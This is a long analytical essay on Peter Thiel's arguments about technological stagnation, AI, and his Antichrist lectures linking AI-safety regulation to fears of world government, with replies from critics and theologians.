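Thiel has said less about how AI might go wrong than about the danger of stagnation, a future in which too little changes. That fear is why he wants AI built at all. He described it in an essay for National Review in October 2011 and returned to it in June 2025, when the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him for a New York Times podcast. The newspaper published the transcript on 26 June as *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*.

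### What has slowed

In *The End of the Future*, Thiel judged technology by the hopes of the 1950s and 1960s. He wrote that travel had grown faster for four centuries, with better sailing ships, then railways, then cars and aircraft, until the supersonic Concorde retired in 2003. Oil cost more in real terms than it had in the crisis of 1979 and 1980. Environmentalism and fear of the bomb had held back nuclear power. Computing was his great exception. Pollack (2011) quotes the passage on computing in *Whither Hence?* but finds the essay "a shade too gloomy".

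Thiel admitted that progress is hard to measure. He wrote that a scientist needs half a lifetime to master one field, so nobody can properly compare nanotechnology with cryptography, string theory and hundreds of others. He therefore used money as an indirect test. Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel* quotes his reasoning that technical progress should make people richer, though other factors may offset it, so if people are not much richer, there has probably been little progress. He argued that American wages and incomes had stagnated since 1973.

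Wages also depend on how employers and workers share the gains, so output per hour is a better measure. In the United States it grew by about 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 and by a little under 2 per cent over the following half-century. It doubles in 25 years at the first rate and in almost 40 at the second. These figures support the claim that growth slowed, which economists such as Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon have also made, but growth remained well above zero.

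In a 2026 interview with The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine, Thiel still called measurement "extremely difficult", but he offered a calculation. He said universities produce about 100 times as many PhDs as in the 1920s, so even if science is advancing as fast as it did then, the average scientist achieves 99 per cent less. The arithmetic is right, but the same fall would occur if the easy discoveries had run out. Thiel acknowledges that explanation but prefers a cultural one. He also said that people who point to gains nobody can measure, such as happiness, probably agree with him in secret, which makes his thesis harder to disprove.

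Energy, one of the fields he listed, has advanced since 2011. He wrote that without dramatic breakthroughs, cheap and dirty coal, rather than wind or solar power, might replace expensive oil. Between 2010 and 2023, the average cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent, and coal's share of American electricity dropped from over 40 per cent to about 16. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025), a reply from the University of Washington, objects that he overlooks this kind of change, in which small improvements accumulate until they transform an industry, but accepts his complaint that institutions have become rigid.

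### Fear as the cause

Thiel's explanation for the slowdown connects it to AI safety. He thinks nuclear weapons made people wonder whether science was a trap, and that the reaction came about 25 years later, when a more cautious generation had grown up. He told The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025) that environmentalism had turned against technology in general, and that this was why people worried about the climate did not build reactors. He had described the same retreat from science at Oxford, with nuclear power as its model.

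His main example is partly right. India tested a bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and Thiel believes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's real job since then has been to stop such technology from spreading. He told The Harvard Salient that regulators had approved "basically no" reactor designs in almost 50 years, but the commission has certified several. Two reactors built to one of those designs opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost, which supports his complaint about delay more than his claim about approvals.

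Thiel told The Spectator that replacing eccentric physicists with conformists gives us a "really lame world where nothing happens", though he conceded that this world is perhaps less likely to blow up. His instinct is still to push back against the caution.

### Why he thinks a society needs growth

Thiel told Douthat that the middle class consists of people who expect their children to do better than they did. He thinks a society stops being middle-class when people lose that expectation. He reasons that without growth, one person can gain only if another loses, so politics becomes a fight over who bears the losses.

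Governments, for example, borrow on the assumption that the economy will grow. Suppose a country owes as much as it produces in a year, pays 3 per cent interest and borrows only to cover that interest. If its economy also grows by 3 per cent a year, the debt stays at 100 per cent of output. If growth is 1 per cent, the debt reaches 180 per cent after 30 years, and the government has to raise taxes, cut spending or let prices rise. Thiel told The Harvard Salient that student debt and the large number of PhDs depend on future growth in the same way. He also expects inheritance to matter more for young people if the economy stays slow, since there would be little new wealth compared with the old.

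Japan is a counterexample. Its economy has grown slowly since the early 1990s and its public debt is more than twice its yearly output, yet it has remained orderly and democratic. Thiel's evidence for the link between stagnation and conflict is also mixed. He told the student magazine that inequality in the United States rose much more during the stagnation than before it, but acknowledged that this was a correlation. He told The Spectator that globalisation was to blame for the rise.

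### What he told Douthat about AI

In the interview, Thiel called AI more than a "nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society, and compared it to the internet in the late 1990s. He estimated that the internet had added perhaps one percentage point to annual growth for 10 or 15 years. He was not sure that AI would be enough to end the stagnation.

Thiel doubted the larger forecasts because he did not think a shortage of intelligence was holding progress back. He said Silicon Valley is fixated on IQ. But there are already many clever people, and science has slowed despite them, perhaps because institutions do not tolerate the unorthodox ones. If so, adding many clever machines would not help much. Douthat asked whether AI might also be brilliant and conformist. Thiel accepted the risk but said people should be trying AI because, as Complex's *Peter Thiel Hesitates When Asked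 if the Human Race Should Survive* quotes him, "the alternative is total stagnation".

He wanted AI because he saw little progress elsewhere. He told Douthat that he would have preferred progress on several fronts, including trips to Mars and a cure for dementia, and that it was unhealthy to depend on one technology. That December he told The Spectator that a society would be crazy to refuse AI if it had no other "vector of growth".

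### The hesitation

Douthat raised the idea, common among people who build AI, that machines might succeed humanity or merge with it. He suggested that Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel began to answer, stopped, and said the question contained many others. When Douthat asked again whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes.

He said he also wanted people to solve their deepest problems radically. He described the transhumanist ideal as turning the natural body into an immortal one. He complained that existing ways of changing the body were too small, and said that orthodox Christianity makes the same complaint about transhumanism because it would change the body but not the soul.

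Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* took the pause as a sign that Thiel was weighing the merits of human extinction as if it were an abstract puzzle. Alexander Stern, a critic of Thiel writing in the Catholic magazine Commonweal, read it more charitably as the product of a zealous faith in progress. Thiel's answer supports Stern's reading, because he seems to have hesitated over what would count as the human race enduring if people became immortal. Thiel had criticised the Singularity Institute for giving up its transhumanism, and here he showed that he had kept his own. This matters for the argument about safety, because someone who hopes that technology will abolish death has an unusually strong reason not to wait for it.

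### Fear of catastrophe as a route to power

When Douthat asked what the Antichrist meant to him, Thiel replied, "How much time do we have?" (Fortune, 2026). He said that stories about the Antichrist usually have a plot hole, because they never explain why the world submits to the villain's hypnotic speeches. Thiel's explanation drew on the argument he had made to Robinson, that "one-world governance" is people's "default political solution" to every great danger. He added that a leader who talks about such dangers "nonstop" can ask for power over everyone, and frightened people will grant it.

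Thiel said that in the seventeenth century one could imagine an evil scientist using a machine to take over the world, but that people are now too scared of science for that. He said the more likely ruler is someone who promises to stop science, and he named Greta Thunberg. Joe Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with Thiel and others, reads the remark about one-world governance as the reason Thiel turned to theology in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. The Nerd Reich complained in the headline of *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* that the newspaper had not thought to ask that question, although Douthat did ask whether such a ruler might use the tools that Thiel's own company builds.

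Thiel's explanation has some historical support as an account of how governments gain emergency powers, but it described 2025 poorly. Thunberg held no office, and the German Greens had left government in May. According to Commonweal, the Trump administration's AI plan promised to exempt AI companies from environmental rules and to cut funding to states that regulated them too heavily. Congress did, however, drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The politicians in charge were offering growth and national strength, which suggests that fear of technology is one of several popular appeals.

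Stern agreed with Thiel that regulation should not be mainly about safety. He thought talk of terrible danger flatters the AI companies, because it presents their product as all-powerful and them as the only people fit to control it. He wanted ordinary laws enforced against them, and argued that this would help technology by making companies create real value. Thiel's account of the slowdown treats regulation mostly as an obstacle, so it hardly allows for rules that help technology.

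### Would slowing AI mean stagnation?

Thiel's own estimate suggests that halting AI would cause a serious loss but not total stagnation. If AI would raise yearly growth from 2 to 3 per cent, as he thinks the internet did for a while, and a halt delayed that increase by five years, the economy would still grow by 10 per cent during the halt. It would end up about 5 per cent smaller than it would have been without the halt, which in the United States is a loss of more than $1 trillion a year. A halt would cause total stagnation only if AI supplied nearly all future growth, and AI would then matter far more than he told Douthat it did.

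The kind of halt MIRI wants would also leave existing models in use. Companies take a long time to absorb a new technology. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but American manufacturers got most of the benefit of electric motors only in the 1920s, after rebuilding their factories. Businesses could keep learning to use today's AI for years while nobody trained a more powerful system.

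A limit on AI also does not prevent progress elsewhere. When The Spectator asked for a way out of stagnation, Thiel said that new cures and new kinds of nuclear power would require governments to deregulate the agencies that approve them. A country could do that while restricting the largest AI projects, and could even use the deregulation to pay for the restrictions.

His better argument is that temporary limits tend to last. If fear of nuclear weapons held back civil reactors for decades, as he believes, a five-year pause on AI might become a fifty-year one. In the example above, the loss would then grow from 5 per cent to almost 40 per cent. Supporters of a pause would need to say in advance what evidence would end it.

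### His estimate after the advances of 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. AI systems now write much of the software at the companies that develop them and do a growing share of the research.

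Thiel had partly anticipated this. Fortune's *Peter Thiel previously warned AI is a bigger threat to tech roles* (2026) reports that he told Tyler Cowen in 2024 that AI threatened technical work more than creative work. He mentioned a forecast that models would solve American mathematics olympiad problems, which are set for school pupils, within three to five years. Less than three years later, AI had helped settle one of the most famous questions in mathematics. The result also counts against the worry that AI would be clever but conformist, since generations of mathematicians had failed to find a proof.

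It weakens his economic estimate less. A proof adds almost nothing to national output, and mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer and no agency has to approve it. Thiel prefers to measure progress by aircraft speeds, cures for cancer and income per person. Even if AI designs a new drug quickly, the drug still has to go through years of trials.

His comparison of AI with the internet doesn't hold for AI research. The internet helped engineers share their work, but it did not design its own successor. If AI does more and more of the work of improving AI, each advance can speed up the next, as Yudkowsky argued before Thiel gave him money. An estimate based on the 1990s would then be too low, perhaps by a lot.

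Faster progress makes it harder to claim stagnation, but it also makes the safety worry more urgent, because researchers have less time to understand each system before a stronger one replaces it. Thiel can fairly reply that a halt would now delay more discoveries. But in 2025 he argued that people had much to lose by refusing AI, because it was useful, and little to fear from accepting it, because it was limited. The claim that they have little to fear gets harder to defend as AI becomes more powerful.

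Thiel's position has shifted a little. In December 2025 he told The Spectator that AI was not big enough to solve the American budget deficit. He also disliked how much it favoured large companies, and thought it would probably replace workers more than it helped them, so that many people would feel they were losing what others gained. He expects growth to prevent that kind of conflict. In September 2026 Mathias Döpfner, the head of the publisher Axel Springer, asked him about stagnation. According to the website CEO Interviews, whose summaries are partly AI-written, Thiel said he had changed his mind "to some extent" and that people were now debating whether AI was moving too fast. He maintained that progress in the physical world had slowed since the 1970s.

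This revision does not seem to have changed his view of regulation. He attacked regulation again in the Nashville lectures, which began on 28 September, according to Tuddenham.

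## The 2025 San Francisco lectures on the Antichrist

In June 2025, Thiel spent a few minutes telling Douthat how fear of catastrophe could make one person ruler of the world. That autumn he lectured on the subject for about eight hours over four evenings at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco. Gizmodo noted that he also added Yudkowsky to his examples, apparently for the first time.

### Four evenings off the record

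ACTS 17 Collective, a nonprofit, organised the lectures. Its name is short for Acknowledging Christ in Technology and Society and also refers to the Bible chapter in which Paul preaches to the thinkers of Athens. The group tries to reach wealthy technology leaders, according to *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (Smith, 2025). Michelle Stephens leads the group, and her husband, Trae Stephens, is an investor at Thiel's firm Founders Fund. Tickets cost $200 and sold out before the first evening. The organisers banned phones and told the audience that everything was off the record.

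The first lecture was on 15 September, the third on 29 September and the last on 6 October. The secrecy ended on 18 September, when Kiran Kulkarni, a software developer who had attended the first lecture, published his notes. Stephens told him on X that he had broken the rule and would lose his ticket without a refund. Giatti (2025), in *ACTS 17 Collective pulls attendee's ticket for Peter Thiel's 'Antichrist' lecture series*, could not establish whether the notes were accurate. Thiel seems to have enjoyed the attention. Clarke (2025), in *Tech billionaire Thiel claims regulators are the 'antichrist'*, quotes him telling one audience that secrecy was "a pretty good marketing shtick".

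On 10 October, four days after the last lecture, The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025) described leaked recordings of the series. The Guardian, Reuters and Reason also obtained recordings or transcripts. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* printed excerpts from transcripts that its author had checked against audio he agreed not to release. Eight hours of speech comes to roughly 70,000 words, and these outlets printed a small part of it, so a topic's absence from their extracts does not show that Thiel left it out of the lectures.

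Much of the lectures' content was old. The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?* reported that Thiel had already given off-the-record versions at Oxford, Harvard and the University of Austin. Bradley Onishi, a scholar then writing a book that covers Thiel's ideas, told Gazetteer SF for *The Holy Hypocrisy of Peter Thiel's Armageddon* that he found "not much new" in Kulkarni's notes.

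### From Armageddon to a world state

Reason reports that Thiel introduced himself as a "humble classical liberal" who departed from that creed only in his fear of the Antichrist. He defined the Antichrist as "an evil king or tyrant or anti-messiah who appears in the end times".

Thiel's argument starts from dangers he considers real. Kulkarni's notes list AI, biological weapons and nuclear war. He argued that people who constantly hear about such dangers come to fear Armageddon, the site of the last battle in the Bible and Thiel's term for any catastrophe that ends civilisation. Frightened people then want peace on any terms. In a passage Michaelson quotes in *Peter Thiel’s Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*, Thiel worried that "you don't think too hard about the details of the peace" and so accept an unjust one. He again gave "peace and safety" as the slogan of the person who offers it.

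Only a power above all nations could keep such a promise. In the second lecture, Thiel turned to *Leviathan* (1651), in which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people escape violence by submitting to a sovereign strong enough to keep them all in awe. Thiel imagined a new Leviathan that the Antichrist would ride "to take over the world". On this account, other people build a world state for decent reasons, and the Antichrist takes it over. Thiel can therefore connect well-meaning campaigners with a tyrant they would hate.

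Thiel thought governments had already built some of the machinery. In the third lecture, he described a system of tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions that had developed over 25 years and made it "quite difficult to hide one's money". Banks send most international payment instructions through one network, SWIFT, and governments exchange information about foreigners' bank accounts under an agreement called the Common Reporting Standard. Thiel connected this system to a verse in the Book of Revelation in which nobody can buy or sell without the mark of the beast.

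Like the Swiss bank accounts he had mentioned to Cowen, this is evidence of closer surveillance, not of a common government. Thiel also mentioned that the United States does not take part in the Common Reporting Standard. This exception weakens the example further, because a strong country was able to refuse, which no country could do in the world state he fears.

One lecture was about how quickly the Antichrist could take power, since he has only one lifetime to conquer the world. Thiel admitted that this sounds like a "medieval fantasy", but argued that power can now grow very fast, as fortunes do. As he made this point, he handed $200, the price of a ticket, to someone in the audience. He expected a "youthful conqueror", because Christ and Alexander the Great both died at about 33, though he allowed that among today's elderly leaders "66 is the new 33".

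Thiel also connected this argument to his older one about stagnation. He said that existential risk "pushes us towards stagnation and distracts us from it", meaning that fear makes people stop science and keeps them from noticing that it has stopped.

### The mad scientist and the Luddite

The best-known passage comes from the first lecture, in which Thiel said that in the seventeenth or eighteenth century the Antichrist "would have been a Dr. Strangelove", a scientist doing "evil crazy science", but that in the twenty-first century he is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Thiel gave the same reason he had given Douthat, that science now frightens people.

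Thiel's historical claim is mostly supposition. Seventeenth-century Protestants who looked for the Antichrist usually identified him as the pope, as Thiel pointed out, according to Kulkarni's notes. One case does fit: some Russian believers called Peter the Great the Antichrist, and he brought in Western shipbuilding and sciences and made his nobles shave off their beards. But that case also suggests that people already feared new things 300 years ago, which leaves less of a reversal for Thiel to explain.

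### What he said about Thunberg and Yudkowsky

News coverage often merged three different claims about the people Thiel named.

| Claim | Thiel's words | Lecture |
|---|---|---|
| They are the Antichrist | None in the published extracts | None |
| They resemble the type | "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer" | First |
| They are the Antichrist's soldiers | "the legionnaires of the Antichrist like Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Greta Thunberg" | Second |

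The headline of AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) fairly paraphrases the third claim. Clarke's headline equates regulators themselves with the Antichrist, which goes further than any published quotation. Michaelson prints the second and third claims as one passage, with the soldiers first, although Reason places the claims in different lectures. He also lists the investor Marc Andreessen among Thiel's candidates for the Antichrist without a supporting quotation. In The Guardian's extracts, Thiel joked that Andreessen could not be the Antichrist because the Antichrist is popular.

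"Someone like Greta" could include Greta Thunberg herself, but Thiel's other requirements make it hard to take the people he named as serious candidates for the Antichrist. He dismissed Joe Biden and Xi Jinping as too uncharismatic, according to Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* (2025), and said that Bill Gates was not "remotely able" to be the Antichrist. Thiel told his audience that anyone far past 33 is running out of time to take over the world, and Yudkowsky had turned 46 four days before the first lecture. Thunberg, at 22, was young enough, but she led neither a party nor a state. Thiel saw a likeness to the Antichrist in what Thunberg and Yudkowsky want people to stop doing.

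It is also unclear whether Thiel thinks the Antichrist is a person. In Kulkarni's notes, he says that the modern Antichrist "can only be understood as an individual, not merely an institution". Christensen, in *Antichrist or Armageddon?*, reads Thiel's earlier interviews and writings as describing a worldwide authoritarian system. Thiel has also said that one can think of the Antichrist as an ideology or a system. He may have changed his mind, or Kulkarni may have misheard him. If the Antichrist is a system, neither Thunberg nor Yudkowsky could be the Antichrist, and only the claim about legionnaires would make sense.

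Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, interprets Thiel's word "legionnaire" as meaning an unwitting helper. That interpretation fits the rest of Thiel's argument, in which the Antichrist captures what others have built, and his later description of the pope as a "useful idiot". The published extracts do not settle whether Thiel 
told his audience that he meant this. Without that qualification, the word suggests loyalty to an evil cause, since a legionnaire normally knows which army he is in.

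Thiel also said that the three legionnaires "argue for world government to stop science", which describes none of them well. Bostrom counted permanent stagnation as a catastrophe in his paper. Yudkowsky wants to halt one technology by treaty, and he has said that he might make an exception for AI trained only to solve problems in biology. Thunberg wants governments to act on a scientific finding and has not proposed stopping science. In 2019 she told the United States Congress to listen to the scientists.

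Thiel told the audience that he would hear out anyone who sincerely argued that Donald Trump was the Antichrist. His spokesman told The Washington Post that Thiel does not believe this and was challenging Trump's liberal critics to make a case that he thinks they cannot make. Elsewhere in the lectures, Thiel said that some "wannabe Antichrists" would give their souls for a Nobel Peace Prize. The Nerd Reich took this as a possible reference to Trump, who was campaigning for the prize at the time, but Thiel did not name anyone in that sentence.

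### The replies

Yudkowsky responded through The Washington Post, saying he understood that authorities from several Christian denominations, whom he did not name, did not consider Thiel's views "compatible with conventional Christian belief". He is probably right about most churches, but his reply does not address Thiel's secular argument that a treaty strong enough to stop AI would create a power that someone could abuse. Thunberg declined to comment when Fortune asked her early the next year.

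The historian Matthew Avery Sutton was more worried about what the Antichrist label does to politics. In an article quoted in The Week's *Religion*, he wrote that Americans have applied it to New Deal officials, communists and Saddam Hussein. Once people see their opponents as agents of Satan, he argued, compromise becomes "complicity" and violence "begins to look sanctifying". Lichtenberg similarly objects that nobody can discuss a particular AI rule in good faith with people who think its supporters serve the Antichrist. He also remarks on how well the theory suits Thiel's investments.

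These objections concern the consequences of Thiel's language, so they would apply even if he were right about world government. Thiel has given a reason for using that language despite such consequences. In the third lecture, quoted at length in HotAir's *Peter Thiel's Take on the Antichrist Is Interesting* (2025), he said he could argue rationally against a one-world state, for example that it would turn the planet into a prison and probably have very high taxes. But he said that people who leave out the Bible "will never find it scary enough" and so will never really resist.

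Thiel comes close to using the method he condemns. He describes an Antichrist who wins obedience by frightening people with Armageddon, and he wants to use fear of the Antichrist to make people resist. The two are not equivalent, because Thiel is asking people to refuse a power rather than grant one. But resistance can still become an excuse for abuses, and Thiel seemed comfortable with that. Reason reports that he spoke approvingly of Cold War anti-communism, under which "you could do some pretty bad stuff" because the communists were so much worse, and praised the CIA of that time as a "rogue thing".

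Lonsdale, the Palantir co-founder, offered the friendliest reading, which he presented as his own and not Thiel's. He compared the Antichrist to a beginner's rough model of a complicated game, which starts as a guess at a good strategy and improves as the player finds out where it fails. Lonsdale thinks an old story about a ruler of the whole earth can similarly help people think about a one-world state of total "safety", whether or not they believe the prophecy literally. He is Jewish and does not need the Christian doctrine for this. He also stresses that the United States could itself become the Antichrist if it turned into a uniform world order, a danger that Thiel acknowledged in the lectures too.

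Lonsdale's reading makes the lectures more reasonable. But a beginner improves a model of a game by losing, and Lonsdale does not suggest what evidence would show that the Antichrist model was wrong. In *Fear and Loathing in San Francisco*, Canterel illustrates the problem by asking whether the calls for limits that Thiel blames on the Antichrist might really be the katechon, the force that holds the Antichrist back. Thiel warned that the Antichrist might pose as the katechon, so each side can use the same story to accuse the other. Lonsdale's reading also drops what Thiel considered essential, since a thinking aid that works equally well for unbelievers is unlikely to be as frightening as Thiel wants it to be.

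### From a safety law to a world ruler

On 29 September 2025, the day of the third lecture, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on the most powerful AI models. Several AI safety groups had campaigned for it. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and report serious incidents to a state office. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

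Most AI safety advocates work for rules of roughly this kind, which restrict a few large developers and leave everyone else alone. To get from there to Thiel's Antichrist, several other things would have to happen:

1. Other countries adopt similar rules and bind themselves to them by treaty.
2. The treaty creates a permanent body with its own inspectors.
3. That body gains the power to punish governments, instead of just reporting violations to them.
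4. Its authority spreads from AI to other technologies, and then to matters such as money and speech.
5. Its members lose the power to leave.
6. One ruler or faction takes control of it, and nobody can remove them.

Thiel does not explain the fourth or fifth step in the published extracts, though he may have discussed them in the rest of the eight hours. His financial examples come closest to the fourth, because in them governments use rules against terrorism and tax evasion to monitor ordinary payments.

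Yudkowsky proposes much stricter controls than the California law. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published the day after Thiel's first lecture, he and Soares suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. That is about one server, which a university department or a small company might buy. They would also ban publishing research into more efficient AI methods. In *Time* in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that had not signed the agreement he proposed.

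This is the best evidence for Thiel's view, because a country that risks bombardment by staying outside a treaty cannot freely opt out, at least for one technology. But the states that carried out the attack would keep their own governments and armies. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Saddam Hussein from getting a bomb, and the raid did not bring world government any closer. Yudkowsky's plan covers the first two steps and, for AI alone, part of the third, but none of the last three.

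A long chain of steps can look less likely than it is. If each of the six steps had a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all six would be under 2 per cent, but at 90 per cent each it would be 53 per cent. Yudkowsky has warned against dividing a prediction into many stages and giving each a modest probability, because people tend to underestimate how much one stage makes the next more likely. For example, a single disaster might push governments through several steps at once.

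Thiel's point about fear is strongest here. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance in the United States, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Few members of Congress had time to read it properly. Yet some of its powers lapsed in 2020, when Congress failed to renew them. Congress had kept the authority to let those powers end, and a treaty on AI could likewise include an expiry date and a right to withdraw.

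Lichtenberg (2026) adds in *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked* that voters can remove the governments that carry out agreements such as the Paris climate accord. The United States has left the accord twice, which is bad for the climate but eases the worry that such agreements lead to world government. An AI treaty that members could leave so easily might fail to prevent a catastrophe, so advocates of a treaty strong enough to work still have to explain how they would keep it from becoming permanent.

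Tax Research UK's *Thiel and the Antichrist* (2025) rejects the choice between the Antichrist and Armageddon and asks for "the ordinary work of accountable government", including democratic oversight of risky technologies before companies release them. This proposal answers the lectures better than it answers the hardest version of the problem, since one country's parliament cannot oversee a laboratory in another. But the proposal describes the California law well. Thiel declined to give his audience a "systematic formula" for resisting the Antichrist and told them to think for themselves. A listener who did could have shared his fear of a world state, supported the law that Newsom signed that day, and still opposed any treaty that its members could not leave.

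## The First Things essays, the Rome lectures and the Catholic replies

Thiel gave his San Francisco lectures off the record, but he has set out much of their theology in two essays for *First Things*, written with his friend Sam Wolfe. In *Voyages to the End of the World* (November 2025), they look for the Antichrist in four works of fiction. In *The Pope and the Antichrist* (July 2026), they argue that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times. Between the two essays, Thiel lectured in Rome, and Catholic writers began to answer him. AI takes up very little of either essay, but they contain his fullest published account of the ruler he thinks AI regulation would help.

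### What Thiel took from Girard and Schmitt

René Girard thought that once people have food and shelter, they do not know what else to want, so they copy the desires of people they admire. Two people who want the same thing become rivals, others join in, and the quarrel spreads. In Girard's account, early societies restored peace by blaming one victim for everything and uniting to kill or drive out that person. The Gospels made this less effective by telling the story of the crucifixion from the innocent victim's side. People still look for scapegoats, but persecuting them no longer brings the same relief, so nothing reliably stops a conflict before it destroys everyone. Girard's own answer was to imitate Jesus and renounce violence.

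Thiel's link between the Antichrist and a world state comes largely from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933. Schmitt held that politics consists in distinguishing friends from enemies. He saw a single world state as the Antichrist's reign, and he looked for a katechon, the biblical restrainer, to prevent it.

Bullard's *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* traces how Schmitt's theology reached Thiel. In the summer of 1996, Thiel attended a conference of Girard's followers at Stanford. Wolfgang Palaver, an Austrian theologian and peace activist, gave a paper there that he meant as an attack on Schmitt. Palaver said that Schmitt's greatest failure was mistaking Hitler for a katechon. Revulsion at the Nazis' crimes then helped bring about the United Nations, a step towards the unity Schmitt dreaded. Thiel hurried to introduce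 himself to Palaver afterwards. Eight years later, Thiel presented a paper praising Schmitt at a seminar he had paid for, with Girard and Palaver among the eight participants.

Thiel combined the two thinkers in an unrecorded lecture in Paris in 2023, which Bullard reconstructed from people who were there. He suggested that the Antichrist might be someone like Nick Bostrom. He also drew on Girard to argue that a world state was more to be feared than a technological disaster, because it would suppress rivalry for decades until it broke out in violence that ended civilisation. People who gave up their freedom for safety would then lose both. The prediction is hard to test. The Tokugawa shoguns, who closed Japan to most foreigners and controlled weapons tightly, kept the peace for more than two centuries, and their rule ended in a fairly short civil war. But Japan, unlike a world state, still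 had an outside world.

Girard's theory can also be turned against Thiel. If the oldest human error is to unite against a culprit, Thiel seems to commit it when he names Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg as the Antichrist's legionnaires. After the remark about the pope and China, Massimo Faggioli complained to the National Catholic Reporter about Thiel's war mentality. His complaint would apply equally to Schmitt's division of the world into friends and enemies. Thiel knows the risk, and Bullard quotes him as saying that people who talk too much about Armageddon may be "secretly pushing the agenda of the Antichrist".

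Other readers of Girard have tried to separate him from Thiel. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* objects that Girard's whole work takes apart the justifications people give for violence, and so cannot supply a new one. Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power* finds the critics who blame Girard for Thiel's right-wing politics unconvincing.

### The trouble with a restrainer

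Critical Legal Thinking's *Carl Schmitt* (2018) explains that Paul's letter mentions the katechon, or restrainer, in two consecutive verses. The Greek is neuter in one ("what is now restraining him") and masculine in the other ("the one who now restrains"), so the restrainer could be a force or a person. It holds back lawlessness, and with it the Antichrist. But Christ returns only after the Antichrist has appeared, so the restrainer also delays the return that Christians are supposed to hope for.

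In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, Palaver (2025) concludes that Christians should be wary of the katechon. He writes that a katechon "contains" violence in both senses of the word, because it uses some violence to prevent more, as the scapegoat mechanism did. His example is the Grand Inquisitor in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who tells the returned Christ to leave and never return because he disturbs the established order. Palaver also doubts that Paul wrote the letter that mentions the katechon, which scholars date anywhere from the 50s to the early second century. In another letter, Paul warns against people who promise "peace and security", which is what a katechon promises.

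Palaver credits Thiel with seeing part of the problem, since Thiel often says that a katechon can turn into the Antichrist. A power strong enough to stop every would-be ruler of the world is probably strong enough to rule it. Thiel has also warned people not to "immanentize the katechon", which roughly means not to mistake any earthly power for the prophesied restrainer. Palaver thinks this warning is confused, because a katechon is already an earthly power and the mistake is to treat it as holy. Schmitt treated Hitler this way, and in March 2024 a council chaired by the head of the Russian Orthodox Church did the same with Russia, calling the invasion of Ukraine a "holy war" and Russia a katechon against a satanic West.

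Anyone who wants the United States to win the AI race in order to hold China back treats America as the katechon. By Thiel's own reasoning, the more America succeeds, the more closely people should watch what it does with the technology.

Palaver wants nations to accept limits on their sovereignty and cooperate without forming a centralised state. His proposal involves neither an empire nor a world government, and is close to what supporters of an AI treaty among independent countries want. He doesn't explain how the cooperating nations would deal with a member that cheats.

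### Four stories about science

In "Voyages to the End of the World", Thiel and Wolfe ask whether science will "summon or suppress the Antichrist". They begin with *New Atlantis* (1626), an unfinished novella by Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who promoted experimental science. In it, European sailors who have left Peru drift to Bensalem, a rich and hidden island. The island's research college, Salomon's House, has invented miraculous medicines, aircraft and submarines. The college sends out spies to collect Europe's discoveries and decides which of its own to publish. Its purpose is "the effecting of all things possible", which Matthew's Gospel treats as a power reserved for God.

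Bacon mentions a king but says little about who governs. Thiel and Wolfe answer that it is Joabin, a learned Jewish resident who befriends the narrator, and that Joabin is the Antichrist. Their case has four main parts:

- The college divides its work among so many specialists that it needs a general manager, and only Joabin knows the island's laws and customs well enough.
- Joabin descends from a forgotten son of Abraham, and some Christians expected the Antichrist to come from a lost tribe of Israel.
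- "Bensalem" can mean "son of peace" or "son of safety", which recalls the Antichrist's supposed slogan.
- The Father of the college describes weapons stronger than Europe's and lets the narrator publish his words, which Thiel and Wolfe take as notice of an invasion.

The missing ending, they conclude, would have been a global technocratic empire under the Antichrist.

The clues are thin. The belief that the Antichrist would be a Jew has a long and ugly history, but it is not evidence of what Bacon meant. Thiel and Wolfe also decide that Joabin is gay, to match a verse in Daniel. They say the narrator learned Joabin was circumcised "under circumstances too scandalous to print". In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Farrow points out that they added this detail, and he wonders whether it is a dark joke. He agrees that Bacon planted warnings about the island but doubts that Bacon was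 a secret atheist who sympathised with the Antichrist. He refers readers to the scholar Louise Liebeskind, who argues that Bacon was warning of the dangers of the new science. On either reading, a few researchers hold power that nobody outside their college can check.

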